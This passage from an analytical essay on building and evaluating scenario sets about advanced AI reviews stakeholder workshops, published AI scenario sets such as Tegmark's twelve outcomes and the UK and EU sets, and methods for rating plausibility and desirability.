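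The facilitator then used the scenarios to suggest a compromise, arguing that a good measure should work in all three worlds: one where AI has authority, one where decisions need local participation, and one where citizens help to collect the data. The group moved towards combining models with participation, and an NGO member proposed making the modelling tools publicly accessible. The scenario set allowed the facilitator to treat the modellers' position as one worldview among several without accusing anyone of arrogance. Still, a skilled facilitator might have reached the same compromise without the scenarios, and the modellers may have agreed without changing their minds.

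König and colleagues concluded that participants would need a full day to examine the underlying beliefs. They reported no ratings of plausibility or desirability from either workshop, so the project is a guide to building and discussing a set but not to collecting judgements about it.

### Starting from the participants' own values

Researchers in Czechia tried a different order in 2019. They held a one-day workshop in each of three protected landscapes, with a total of 69 participants, including foresters, farmers, mayors and conservation officials. Participants first wrote down what they valued in the local landscape and placed their notes on a chart with four areas: living from nature, in it, with it and as part of it. They then considered how they and their institutions acted on those values and what the effects might be. Finally, they rated the underlying forces that would shape the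 outcome, such as cooperation between public bodies.

The participants' values were very similar. Many put their notes in the middle of the chart because they didn't think their values belonged to a single area, and they often spoke of wanting "balance". They disagreed much more about consequences, such as whether more intensive farming was necessary or harmful. The researchers therefore developed alternative pathways for six contested themes, including tourism, water retention and community life, instead of one complete scenario for each worldview.

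Given this result, organisers building a set about AI may produce a conflict that the participants don't recognise if they sort people into rival value camps at the start. But people can agree on a word such as "balance" without agreeing on what to give up for it, and the Czech participants did differ over how strictly to protect the landscape.

The Czech workshops also had problems that another team could fix. The researchers thought the chart might have influenced what people said they valued, so they recommended starting with an open discussion. They also noticed that participants often described only the good effects of the actions they favoured. Farmers who wanted intensive agriculture, for example, mentioned food and profit but not water pollution. A simple remedy would be to ask each group to name one person who would be worse off in its preferred future.

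### How detail can change a first verdict

The EU Policy Lab's *The futures we build* (2026) describes a tool that starts from worldviews the organisers have already prepared. The tool contains six archetypal societies, each with its own combination of attitudes to matters such as power, nature and technology. The Lab tried out a prototype at its PolyFutures conference on 20 and 21 April 2026.

Participants entered one of the six societies and worked out how its government would function. They considered how citizens take part, how information circulates, who holds power and resources, what procedures officials follow, and what the rest of the world is like. Foresight specialists call this "incasting", which means adding detail on a particular topic to a general outline of a future.

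People quickly labelled some sets of values good and others bad. Many of these first impressions changed during the exercise, as people found tensions in the appealing societies and unexpected strengths in the unappealing ones. One participant recalled that the group's society first looked like an ecological utopia, but on closer inspection "it started to resemble more autocratic regimes".

The same thing could happen with *Common Dividend*, the invented story in which governments tax AI companies jointly and pay every adult an equal share. A group that incasts it has to decide who audits the companies, who keeps the register of eligible adults and what happens to a country that refuses to pay. The answers may require a world tax authority with more power than the group would like. Desirability ratings collected before this exercise could be quite different from ratings collected afterwards.

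The Lab's evidence is an informal report that omits how many people took part and how many changed their minds. Participants also worked in groups, so some may have followed a persuasive colleague. Researchers could test the effect by asking everyone for a private rating before and after incasting, and by giving a second group the same time to discuss the society without adding detail.

In May 2026 the Lab promised to release the tool to the public later that year, after refining it further, and invited people to test the prototype. It does not seem to have released the tool as of early October 2026.

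### Does it matter who builds the set?

In *Value archetypes in future scenarios*, Harmáčková, Eisenack and colleagues (2025) examined whether different kinds of builders produce scenarios with different values. They used 257 scenarios from peer-reviewed publications, a subset of the 460 works about the future covered in *The role of values in future scenarios*. All 257 concern nature and people's relationship with it, not AI.

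The team recorded which of ten value attributes each scenario contained. Some attributes describe what people value, such as food or clean water, and others describe why they value it, such as its usefulness or its worth in itself. A computer then searched for the five combinations of three attributes that together covered the most scenarios. These combinations are archetypes, general types to which many separately written scenarios can belong.

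| Archetype | What people in the scenario value | Scenarios covered |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Nature's material benefits to individuals | 184 (72%) |
| Planned conservation | Nature's material benefits and its services, such as clean water | 133 (52%) |
| Conservationist | Nature's services to individuals | 110 (43%) |
| Fixing for society | Nature's services to society | 88 (34%) |
| Pristine ideals | Nature for itself and for society's well-being | 58 (23%) |

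The percentages add up to more than 100 because a scenario can belong to several archetypes. Seventy-eight scenarios were purely Individualist, while 30 belonged to all five. Together the archetypes covered 243 of the 257 scenarios, or 95 per cent.

The team next compared the archetypes with the people who had helped to design the scenarios. It used a ratio called lift:

lift = P(archetype and builder) / (P(archetype) × P(builder))

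Lift is 1 if an archetype and a type of builder occur together exactly as often as they would if they were unrelated, and above 1 if they occur together more often. For example, community groups helped to design 37 per cent of all the scenarios, so we would expect them to have helped with about 21 of the 58 Pristine ideals scenarios. If the real number were 28, the lift would be about 1.3. (The 28 is invented for this example.)

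Harmáčková and colleagues found that experts and academics were involved in Pristine ideals scenarios less often than expected, and governments and communities more often. Experts were more closely associated with the other archetypes, including the Individualist one. Businesses were linked with both Individualist and Pristine ideals scenarios, but in Pristine ideals scenarios they more often worked alongside governments and citizens' groups. A check on a larger pool of 437 scenarios, including reports from outside academic journals, produced broadly similar results.

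This is reasonable evidence that the choice of builders is connected to the values in the stories, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other. For instance, pristine ideals scenarios were more common in local projects, which may find it easier to involve community groups. One project often produces several scenarios with the same participants, so the sample has fewer than 257 independent cases. Lift also doesn't measure whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

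The results also don't show what the builders wanted, because the same group usually writes several scenarios with opposing values and its members rarely say which they prefer. Harmáčková and colleagues think the stories reflect how their builders connect values with decisions and consequences. An economist who writes a story about greedy people doesn't necessarily favour greed, but she may find it easier to imagine how they would act than how people who revere forests would.

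If something similar holds for AI, a set written only by computer scientists and economists may have detailed stories about productivity but thin ones about friendship, craft or religion. No published study appears to have tested this on AI scenarios with the same method. Inviting a wider range of people is a simple precaution, but Harmáčková and colleagues warn that it achieves little if academics have already fixed the values participants must choose from.

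### Objections to letting stakeholders build it

Critics can say that stakeholders don't really build the set, because facilitators write the final text. This was largely true in Luxembourg, where researchers grouped the stories, chose the ontologies and appointed the writing teams. The researchers reply that sixty people cannot write a coherent story together, and that participants could challenge the drafts in a workshop. They also published detailed reports of the workshops but kept the recordings and transcripts private to protect participants. I think their defence is sound if outsiders can trace each scenario back to the participants' stories and see what the writers left out, as they can in the account of the Cattenom story.

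Using invited stakeholders instead of the public is less of a problem for writing scenarios than for rating them, but the set can still lack some stories if the people who would tell them are absent. In Czechia, large businesses seemed reluctant to join, and freelancers and small entrepreneurs stayed away partly because nobody would pay them for a lost working day. A project about AI could easily lose delivery riders and freelance translators for the same reason. Paying them would help, as would holding workshops in the evening.

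Some participants can also dominate the discussion. The modellers at the greenbelt workshop had expertise that others found hard to question, and AI researchers would have a similar advantage in a discussion about AI. The Luxembourg team changed the leader for each short story, which limits the influence of one confident person but not that of a profession others defer to. Organisers could put technical experts in their own group for the first round, or let them answer factual questions without choosing the storylines. The second option risks non-experts building a story on a technical mistake.

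### Drafting with a language model

Organisers can also have a language model, an AI system that produces text, do the writing. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tried this with ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, on the future of recycling.

The managers worked from a table of seven themes, each with two or three possible trends. Energy, for instance, could be abundant, uncertain or scarce. The table allowed 288 combinations (2⁵ × 3²). Two groups each chose one trend per theme and gave their scenario a title. A facilitator turned the choices into instructions for ChatGPT, refined the drafts with further instructions and brought the results back for discussion. The managers listened to a presentation during the drafting and did not take part in it.

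The two stories were rather similar in style, partly because the groups had made the same choice on four of the seven themes. This is a weakness of letting groups choose freely, whoever does the writing. ChatGPT described one trend as good news although some managers had considered it bad, which started a useful argument. A human writer might have asked the group what it meant and so brought out the disagreement earlier.

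Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that they felt some ownership of the scenarios and that ChatGPT had added value, but were closer to neutral on whether the method was clear. Only half thought the scenario they helped create was the best picture of the future, so taking part didn't seem to make people favour their own scenario uncritically. With six answers and no comparison group using human-written scenarios, the study is a pilot, as Persson and colleagues recognise. The researchers prepared their example scenarios with ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, and newer models may write better ones.

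The main difficulty with using a language model to write the scenarios would remain even if its prose improved. Persson and colleagues point out that they replaced one black box, the expert writer, with another, the model. They also worry that models draw on existing text and could make imagined futures more alike. That would be especially harmful in a worldview-based set, where the writer has to present an unfamiliar outlook convincingly, as its holders see it. A model might give the egalitarian, hierarchist and fatalist scenarios the same reasonable tone and hopeful ending.

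When a model drafts scenarios about AI, its training may also slant how it describes AI or the companies that make it, a risk the Swedish study did not examine. Organisers who use a model could ask it for several drafts from the same choices, show participants the instructions as well as the text, and let people who hold each worldview rewrite the story for that worldview.

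## Which scenario sets exist for advanced AI, and whose values do they carry?

Since 2017, researchers, think tanks and governments have published several scenario sets about advanced AI. None of the seven described here began with a choice of worldviews, the first of the method's four steps. Most began with questions about the technology, such as how fast it will improve and who will control it. The writers' values still shape the scenarios, because the writers decide which futures to leave out, which endings count as good and whom to consult.

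### Sets built on speed and control

The Centre for Future Generations built the five scenarios in *The future of AI* (2025) from nine yes-or-no drivers, but readers see two main variables. The first is whether AI speeds up AI research and makes progress fast, or progress stays gradual. The second is whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings.

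The scenario *Plateau* splits into two endings in 2027, when a fictional company gambles on one last enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people have time to get used to cheap and modest AI. In the second, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and outsiders break its safeguards within months. The endings differ in how well the technology works and whether safeguards hold, but people want much the same things in both. Dinner guests argue about whether automation improves life or only speeds up consumerism, but their argument has no effect on the plot.

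CFG's titles reveal its own judgement of the endings. The two *Plateau* endings are "A bright winter" and "Decentralised mayhem", and another scenario can end in "Silicon blackmail". Anyone using these stories to collect desirability ratings would need to rename the endings first, because the titles would bias readers' ratings.

Scenarios also become outdated quickly. In *Plateau*, progress flattens by late 2026. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that this length had risen from about four minutes to about twelve hours by February 2026. The office warns that the result doesn't apply to all kinds of work, but a respondent today would probably find *Plateau* less plausible than one asked in early 2025, so any plausibility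 rating of an AI scenario should include the date it was given.

The UK set replaced the same office's 2023 set. Officials worked with the AI Security Institute, a government body, and with experts from universities and industry. They scored possible futures from 1 to 5 on six axes: capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. This scoring allows 15,625 (5⁶) different profiles, and the office wrote up five of them.

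| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Effect on jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses in certain sectors and roles | Most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Considerable losses | Many harms hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Many new roles; people stay involved | Mostly secure |
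| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Widespread losses; profits go mainly overseas | Fairly strong |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | Severe risks from systems that don't act as intended |

For the 2023 version, the office started from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13. More than 70 experts contributed to the project, and experts chose the final five by voting for the scenarios that would make the most diverse and informative set, rather than the futures they expected or wanted. The office says that estimating likelihood was outside the scope of the 2026 update.

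The values of British society hardly vary across the five scenarios. Public opinion appears mainly as a cause, in the form of whether people will trust AI enough to use it. The office also assumed that the UK government would not intervene in any scenario, so that officials could test policies against the set. This assumption suits policy testing but would distort desirability ratings. Someone who gives *Transformation Economy* 2 out of 10 may object to the technology or to a government that does nothing while the profits leave the country. The office accepts that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

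*What can Europe's AI-future look like?*, by Beckert and Cuhls, describes the European Commission's set of five scenarios looking ahead to 2040. Commission representatives and experts wrote them together, and Cuhls, a foresight researcher, organised the process. In the first, Europe overtakes the United States and China by inventing a different kind of AI. In the second, a serious AI accident leads the public to demand safety, and European investment in trustworthy systems eventually pays off. In the third, EU countries build up AI for military purposes and join the front-runners. In the fourth, the EU uses general AI and superintelligence (AI roughly equal to people and AI far beyond them) that large companies own and that makes some of its own decisions. In the fifth, the AI boom collapses because nobody can stop AI systems from making things up.

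Beckert and Cuhls treat the first three as successes because Europe catches up, a value judgement that people with other worldviews could reasonably reject. A pacifist might rank the rearmed Europe last. Someone who would like a slower pace might prefer the collapse, even with its stock market crash. In the safety scenario, the public puts safety first only after an accident, and no scenario has Europeans choosing caution because they value it.

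The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers based in Washington, consulted people in far more places. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) had three phases:

- In the first, the team put 22 questions to 55 leading figures in general AI from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Russia.
- In the second, 335 people from 65 countries took part in a Delphi survey, in which participants see one another's answers and can revise their own. It produced 41 possible requirements for governing general AI and five models for international governance.
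- In the third, the project produced five scenarios reaching to 2035.

The 335 Delphi participants gave their views on governance before the scenarios existed, so the survey doesn't show that they found the scenarios plausible or attractive. It also averaged only about five participants per country, too few to represent any national public. Transpolitica's open online survey, *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, drew on the project's interim findings and fed its results back into the study. That gave outsiders some influence on the questions, but they didn't evaluate the finished scenarios.

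The Millennium Project (2026) openly stated its aims when it announced the report, saying that the world was on the road to a fatal mistake and that the report was meant to change that course. It described the scenarios as ways in which the transition to general AI "could go well, or badly". Readers who doubt that general AI will arrive by 2035, or would rather nobody built it, may find that none of the five scenarios starts from their position.

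Leaving differences in values out of the scenarios can be sensible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios and treats values as something decision makers bring with them. It gives the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but may weigh security against innovation differently. Under this approach, everyone reads the same scenarios and may then judge them differently. This avoids a weakness of worldview-based sets, in which values and factual beliefs change together. But it reveals what people value only if someone asks the readers, and the organisations behind the four sets above have not reported asking the public to judge their scenarios.

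### Sets in which values differ

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve long-term outcomes in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised each in a line or two. The outcomes can be grouped by what happens with superintelligence.

| What happens | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| It lives peacefully alongside people | Libertarian Utopia |
| It rules people or keeps them | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Zookeeper |
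| People confine it and use it | Enslaved God |
| It replaces people | Conquerors, Descendants |
| One exists only to prevent others | Gatekeeper |
| Nobody builds it, or the summary doesn't mention it | Egalitarian Utopia, 1984, Reversion, Self-destruction |

A reader's preference between some of these outcomes depends mainly on what they value. Humanity comes to an end in both *Conquerors* and *Descendants*. In *Conquerors*, AI gets rid of people as a threat or a waste of resources, while in *Descendants*, people leave gracefully and regard the AIs as worthy children. A reader who cares only about human survival should rate the two equally badly, but one who cares about what humanity leaves behind may find *Descendants* acceptable. *Benevolent Dictator* and *Protector God* also test how much a reader values freedom. A superintelligence looks after people in both, but it hides its role in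 *Protector God*.

Other contrasts involve more than one difference. In *Libertarian Utopia*, property rights keep the peace, and in *Egalitarian Utopia*, people have abolished property and receive a guaranteed income. But Conn's summary also includes superintelligences in the first and not in the second. Someone who chooses the egalitarian future may want equality or may want to live without superintelligence.

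Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, asked readers which of the twelve scenarios they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and whether they would like an AI helper to be conscious. The published results cover the first 14,866 respondents. Tegmark presented them as charts, with no percentages in the text, and promised regular updates.

Despite its size, the poll is poor evidence about the public. Anyone who came across the invitation could answer, and people interested in a new book about superintelligence are an unusual group. Respondents also gave their preferences among the twelve outcomes without rating how plausible each one was, so it is unclear whether they were choosing among futures they thought could happen. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, later ran a survey intended to measure the attitudes of American adults in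 general. It covered expert-level and superhuman AI and how to regulate them, but its results don't show what the public thinks of the twelve outcomes.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit focused on emerging technology, published two scenarios through its Existential Hope programme, each starting from a position in the debate about AI. In the *Tool AI* pathway, people get most of the benefits of general AI from powerful systems that assist them and have little ability to act on their own. This pathway suits readers who put control and safety first. The *d/acc* pathway (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) relies on local initiative and on technologies that protect people, and suits readers who distrust concentrated power. Neither pathway represents people who want general AI as soon as possible, or people who want much less AI than they already have.

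Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the two reports after interviews and rounds of comments with 26 named people, thirteen for each pathway. According to the *Tool AI* report, nearly every expert interviewed preferred that kind of future, at least for the near term. Their preference may not be an independent judgement of desirability, because they had been chosen to help describe the future they were judging. One online commenter was surprised by it, because only one of 39 people in a poll he had run supported a ban on AI agents, though he noted that his question implied a permanent ban. A member of the Foresight team replied that interviewees mostly saw *Tool AI* as temporary and might have reacted differently to a permanent arrangement. Scenarios should therefore state how long the situation will last, because the same person can rate ten years of it very differently from a permanent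 version.

Foresight also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to publish questions about milestones in each pathway, and offered $5,000 for the eight best commenters. Forecasters can put probabilities on single events this way, but those probabilities do not show how plausible the whole story is. The online commenter mentioned earlier made the most direct criticism of a story's plausibility, objecting that batteries cost too much to store several days of power and that container farms would be very inefficient if they relied on artificial light.

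Participants in Berlin's "Contested Futures" workshop wrote the stories themselves. SCRIPTS, a research cluster, ran the event with a science-fiction bookshop in May 2026. Seventeen people attended, including a doctoral researcher, a company's head of AI and a retired IT specialist (SCRIPTS, *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?*, 2026). The organisers formed three groups and assigned them a dystopia, a utopia and an ambivalent future.

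The dystopian group wrote about a robot doctor's waiting room and an Olympic ceremony in Berlin with screens instead of athletes. In the ambivalent story, some schoolchildren learn with a public AI while richer parents pay for better models. The utopian group found that it had to break up monopolies, share out the profits of technology companies and introduce a basic income before it could picture a good life with AI. *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes the life of Kai, the group's invented teenager, who learns, makes friends and takes part in civic life while AI stays in the background.

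The organisers decided which story would be desirable before anyone wrote it, so the workshop could not discover whether people disagreed. Someone who believes in free markets could find Kai's world oppressive because it heavily limits companies, but the accounts of the event include no ratings from members of the other groups. Hermann says everyone in her group was enthusiastic about the future they had just spent an hour designing. One participant observed that people's worldviews strongly shaped the causes and effects they imagined, which fits Schmidt-Scheele's suggestion that worldviews affect what people find plausible.

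### Who writes and who judges

Research on particular computing products has given outsiders a larger role. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 papers from the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library, published between January 2015 and January 2025, and sorted them by how much power participants had. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

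| Level of participation | Papers | Who wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | The researchers alone |
| Consult: people react to the scenarios | 21 | Experts in 19; experts and others in 2 |
| Include: people can change the scenarios | 13 | Experts in 3; non-experts in 2; both in 6; language models in 2 |
| Collaborate: people help to create them | 17 | Experts in 5; non-experts in 5; both in 7 |
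| Own: people decide the outcome | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |

In 14 of the 21 papers at the "consult" level, people other than the writers judged the scenarios, and in nine of those 14 the judges were non-experts. In 12 of the 17 papers at the "collaborate" level, the people who wrote the scenarios also evaluated them. Helping to write a scenario can make people less independent judges of it, because they know why each event is there and may find the story more believable than a stranger would.

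The review covers only English-language publications from one library, and other researchers might have sorted some papers differently. Its examples are also narrower than advanced AI as a whole, and include voice assistants that give older people health information, tools for journalists to detect deepfakes and smart home devices in social housing. A tenant can say with some confidence how a camera would affect her home, but she has less to go on when asked about superintelligence in 2040. That may help explain why experts have dominated the large sets, though organisers can still ask the public to judge those sets.

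A few organisations also have links to several of these projects. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from AI, published Tegmark's poll and, with the Dubai Future Foundation, helped fund the Millennium Project's interviews. Two of its staff advised Foresight, and five of Foresight's other advisers worked for Anthropic, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft Research. These links don't show that anyone dictated the contents, but a policymaker who finds similar worries or hopes in three sets should check whether the sets are independent before treating the agreement as strong evidence.

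### Do company visions crowd out the alternatives?

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that the companies building general AI have gained too much power over how people picture the future. He compares two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. The first is about a thousand words long and the second about ten thousand, but Barkett finds four moves in both:

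- Each writer distances himself from hype or admits the dangers, and then makes sweeping predictions.
- Each presents general AI as the next stage of human progress, when it depends on decisions by particular companies and investors.
- Each mentions risks in a way that leaves the optimistic conclusion untouched.
- Each makes companies like his own seem necessary to the good future without discussing their commercial interests.

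Barkett calls the result "foreclosure". The essays leave out a slower or more public form of AI development rather than argue against it, so it comes to seem unrealistic. He accepts that there is some truth in a simpler explanation, that chief executives write such essays to reassure investors and regulators. He adds that the essays also help to create the authority they appear to express, by presenting their writers as stewards of humanity's future.

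The scenario sets are evidence against a strong version of this argument, since they include futures in which AI stalls, has little independence or is under local control, and in which Europe succeeds through safety. Foresight's reasons for writing its pathways fit Barkett's complaint better. It thought discussion had concentrated on a few prominent futures involving general AI, short timelines or centralised control, and it wanted to show others in practical detail. The company visions may have both narrowed the debate and provoked people to widen it.

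Barkett's argument is stronger when applied to what the sets leave out. In Tegmark's twelve outcomes, people deliberately prevent superintelligence only through a surveillance state or by giving up modern technology. None of the outcomes is a free society that decides against superintelligence but keeps its hospitals and computers. Altman and Amodei published their company essays seven years later, so those essays can't have caused the omission. It suggests that the idea of unstoppable progress is older and more widespread than the influence of two chief executives. CFG included binding international limits among its drivers, so not every set has this gap.

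Scenario writers can also agree with the companies without having borrowed their views. The Government Office for Science expects AI capabilities to keep increasing in every scenario, and CFG thinks a future without disruption is unlikely. Both may hold these views because of the evidence on recent progress.

Barkett studied how the essays work as texts, not how readers respond to them, and he acknowledges that he had no directly comparable company with a different vision. The Berlin utopia offers a small hint about readers. The people who wrote it had no difficulty imagining tight control over technology companies, but there were only a few of them, and they were at an event about contested futures. A better test would randomly assign people to read either a company essay or an unrelated text of the same length, then have both groups write or rate AI futures. If the company-essay group produced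 fewer alternatives or rated them as less plausible, that would be evidence of crowding out.

### The steps that are missing

No published study of advanced AI appears to complete all four steps: choosing worldviews, building scenarios from them with stakeholders, collecting judgements of each scenario's plausibility and desirability, and combining the results. One of the nearest attempts at collecting judgements is an online exercise called *Scenario Mapping*, which asked people to rank the parts of possible AI futures by plausibility and by impact on society. The organisers planned to combine the parts into scenarios afterwards. Impact is no substitute for desirability, because a high-impact future can be wonderful or terrible.

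A similar form, *Instructions*, treats plausibility as likelihood and defines each answer as a range of probabilities. "Even chance", for example, means 40 to 60 per cent. Fast, moderate and slow progress exclude one another, so someone who answers "even chance" for all three has assigned them at least 120 per cent in total. This scale does not allow such answers, although ordinary plausibility ratings do.

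| Work | Worldviews chosen first? | Who built the scenarios | Outside judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | No, though values differ | One author | Readers' preferences |
| Centre for Future Generations | No | A think-tank team | None reported |
| Government Office for Science | No | Officials and experts | Expert vote on the 2023 shortlist |
| The Millennium Project | No | A project team, after interviews and a Delphi | On governance only |
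| Foresight Institute | No, though values differ | Two writers with 26 advisers | Forecasts of milestones and online comments |
| European Commission | No | Officials and experts | None reported |
| Berlin workshop | No, each group received a type of story | Seventeen participants with coaches | None reported |
| *Scenario Mapping* | No | Scenarios to follow the ratings | Plausibility and impact of separate parts |

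No work in the table includes the first or third step. Only Tegmark did something like the fourth, by charting which outcomes his readers preferred. The Berlin workshop came closest to the second because its participants created the stories, but its organisers had already decided how attractive each one should be.

Researchers could add the third step to an existing set fairly cheaply, for example by asking a representative sample of British adults to rate the five government scenarios. The ratings would show which technological paths people expect and which they fear. They would be less useful for learning whether egalitarians and individualists want different kinds of society, because none of the five scenarios was written from either point of view.

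## How are plausibility and desirability measured and mapped?

Researchers must first decide how people will judge a scenario set, for example by rating or ranking the scenarios, because the format affects the results. Someone who likes four AI futures equally can score each of them 9 out of 10, but if asked to rank them, she has to put one last.

### Five ways of asking

Rating scales ask for a separate number for each scenario, say from 0 to 10. They suit plausibility well, because people can find several rival futures believable at once. But they assume that people use numbers in the same way, which often isn't true. *Waardenoriëntaties, wereldbeelden en maatschappelijke vraagstukken* (Aalbers, 2006), a Dutch methods report, describes a trial in which the polling agency TNS NIPO asked people to score personal values from 1 to 100. Older people and women gave very high scores, while younger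 people and men rarely went above 70. Quite a few people answered from 1 to 10 by mistake. As a result, the agency couldn't tell whether the scores reflected people's values or how they used the scale.

Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's own average. Someone who scores three futures 9, 8 and 7 then gets +1, 0 and −1, and so does someone who scores them 5, 4 and 3. But this loses information if the first person really does like all three futures more. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz also removes people who hardly vary their answers, such as anyone who gives the top score to more than 21 of the 56 values on his list.

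Ranking avoids these problems by making people put the scenarios in order. Milton Rokeach, another psychologist of values, preferred it because values compete in real life and people have to choose. Schwartz objects that two things can matter equally, and that long lists are tiring to rank. Four scenarios are few enough to rank easily, but a ranking doesn't show how much more a reader likes one than another. A reader who loves three futures and dreads the fourth can give the same ranking as one who is nearly indifferent among them all.

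Dividing 100 points among the scenarios records how far apart a reader rates them, but a reader who would be happy in any of four futures and one who fears all four would both give each 25 points. The method is worse for plausibility because it treats the scenarios as if they covered everything that could happen. Adding a fifth box for "something else" would help.

In paired comparisons, people see two scenarios at a time and choose one. A set of n scenarios has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four scenarios need six choices and eight need 28. Analysts often turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each scenario a strength s and assumes that

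P(a reader chooses A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If 75 out of 100 readers choose A over B, the model gives A three times the strength of B. The model assumes that all the scenarios lie on one scale, which fails if readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The choices also show only how people rank the scenarios against each other, so the top-ranked scenario may still be one that nobody wants.

A Delphi survey, like the Millennium Project's, repeats the questions after participants have seen a summary of the group's answers. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND published the classic example in 1963. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. This convergence may reflect learning, but people also move towards a group because they dislike standing out. Such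 conformity matters more for desirability, because an egalitarian who moves towards the average hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake. Researchers should publish the first-round answers beside the final ones.

### From answers to a point on the map

A judgement map needs two numbers for each scenario, one for plausibility and one for desirability. Suppose five people use scales from 0 to 10 to rate *Quiet Handover*, in which institutions gradually pass their work to AI, and *Common Dividend*, in which governments share the revenue from a joint tax on AI companies.

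| Rater | *Quiet Handover*: plausibility | *Quiet Handover*: desirability | *Common Dividend*: plausibility | *Common Dividend*: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Carla | 7 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Elif | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The plausibility scores for *Quiet Handover* add up to 40, an average of 8, and its desirability scores add up to 20, an average of 4. With plausibility on the horizontal axis and desirability on the vertical, the group's point is (8, 4). *Common Dividend* is at (3, 6). If the dividing lines are at 5 on both axes, *Quiet Handover* is in the lower right quadrant (plausible but undesirable) and *Common Dividend* is in the upper left (desirable but implausible).

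Nobody gave *Quiet Handover* a 4 for desirability, though. Three people gave it 2 or less, and two gave it 8 or 9. The average distance from the mean is 3.6 for the desirability scores and only 0.4 for the plausibility scores. The group agrees that this future could happen but disagrees about whether it would be good, which a single dot can't show. Using the median, the middle score, moves the dot to (8, 2) but hides Carla's and Dev's high scores. On Carla's own map, *Quiet Handover* is in the upper right and *Common Dividend* in the lower left.

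The simplest remedy is to plot all five people's scores, or to plot each average with a bar showing the spread. Analysts should do this before they multiply the two scores into one, a step that has its own problems.

### The Dutch survey of four worlds

The Dutch survey that PBL commissioned in 2003 is a well-documented example of measuring desirability, though it was about the future of Dutch society, not AI. The agency wanted to know what quality of life people cared about before judging whether the Netherlands was developing sustainably. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Quality and the future* (2005) summarises the results in English.

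The four worlds came from the scenario families of the UN's climate panel. They differ on two axes, globalisation versus regional development and efficiency versus solidarity. Experts had written the originals, so the team adapted them into texts and picture collages that ordinary people could follow. It drafted the material after a workshop with scenario specialists, revised it during 24 interviews of about 45 minutes each, and then tested it on 179 people.

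Nearly 1,800 people took the main survey online. They read the four descriptions in random order, then divided 100 points among them according to how they thought the Netherlands should develop over the next 20 years. Anyone whose top worlds tied had to pick one. To check whether people had understood the worlds, the team also asked which consequences belonged to each. For example, 72 per cent linked larger income differences to the market world, and only 11 per cent to the neighbourly one.

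| World | What respondents read about | Published share | Average points | Average points in a repeat survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Market | Competition, achievement, small government | 6% | 7 | 8 |
| Safe Region | Protecting Dutch safety, prosperity and culture | 27% | 35 | 33 |
| Global Solidarity | Welfare at home and abroad, with strong public services | 22% | 21 | 22 |
| Caring Region | Neighbourliness, local government, a human scale | 45% | 36 | 37 |

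The published shares differ from the average points because the agency used a "net" method. It assumed that Global Market and Caring Region are opposites, as are Safe Region and Global Solidarity, and subtracted the lower score from the higher within each pair. Aalbers gives the example of someone who awards 30 points to Global Market, 10 to Safe Region, 20 to Global Solidarity and 40 to Caring Region. That person's net scores are 10 for Caring Region (40 − 30), 10 for Global Solidarity (20 − 10) and zero for the other two. The analysts rescaled the net scores so that they averaged 100 points per person.

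The agency chose the net method because more than half the respondents had spread their points fairly evenly, which made the supporters of each world look alike. Aalbers tested the method by comparing how each world's supporters ranked 53 social issues. It gave almost the same results as assigning each person to their favourite world, with correlations of 0.99 or higher, which is a good reason to use it for describing the groups.

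That is a weaker reason to use the net method for counting support. Caring Region and Safe Region are nearly tied on average points, at 36 to 35, but Caring Region leads 45 to 27 under the net method. This method subtracts the points given to a world's opposite. Safe Region loses many points because of support for Global Solidarity, while Caring Region loses few because hardly anyone gave points to Global Market. Support for Global Market is low under both methods, but Caring Region is clearly the most popular world only under the net method. The subtraction also assumes that a person can't want both a competitive economy and close neighbourhoods.

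The descriptions also left out how much incomes would grow in each scenario. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency projected that average European income would rise by 140 per cent between 2000 and 2040 in Global Market but by only 40 per cent in Caring Region. Some respondents might have divided their points differently if they had seen these figures, just as some participants in the EU Policy Lab's exercise changed their verdict once they worked out the details of a society.

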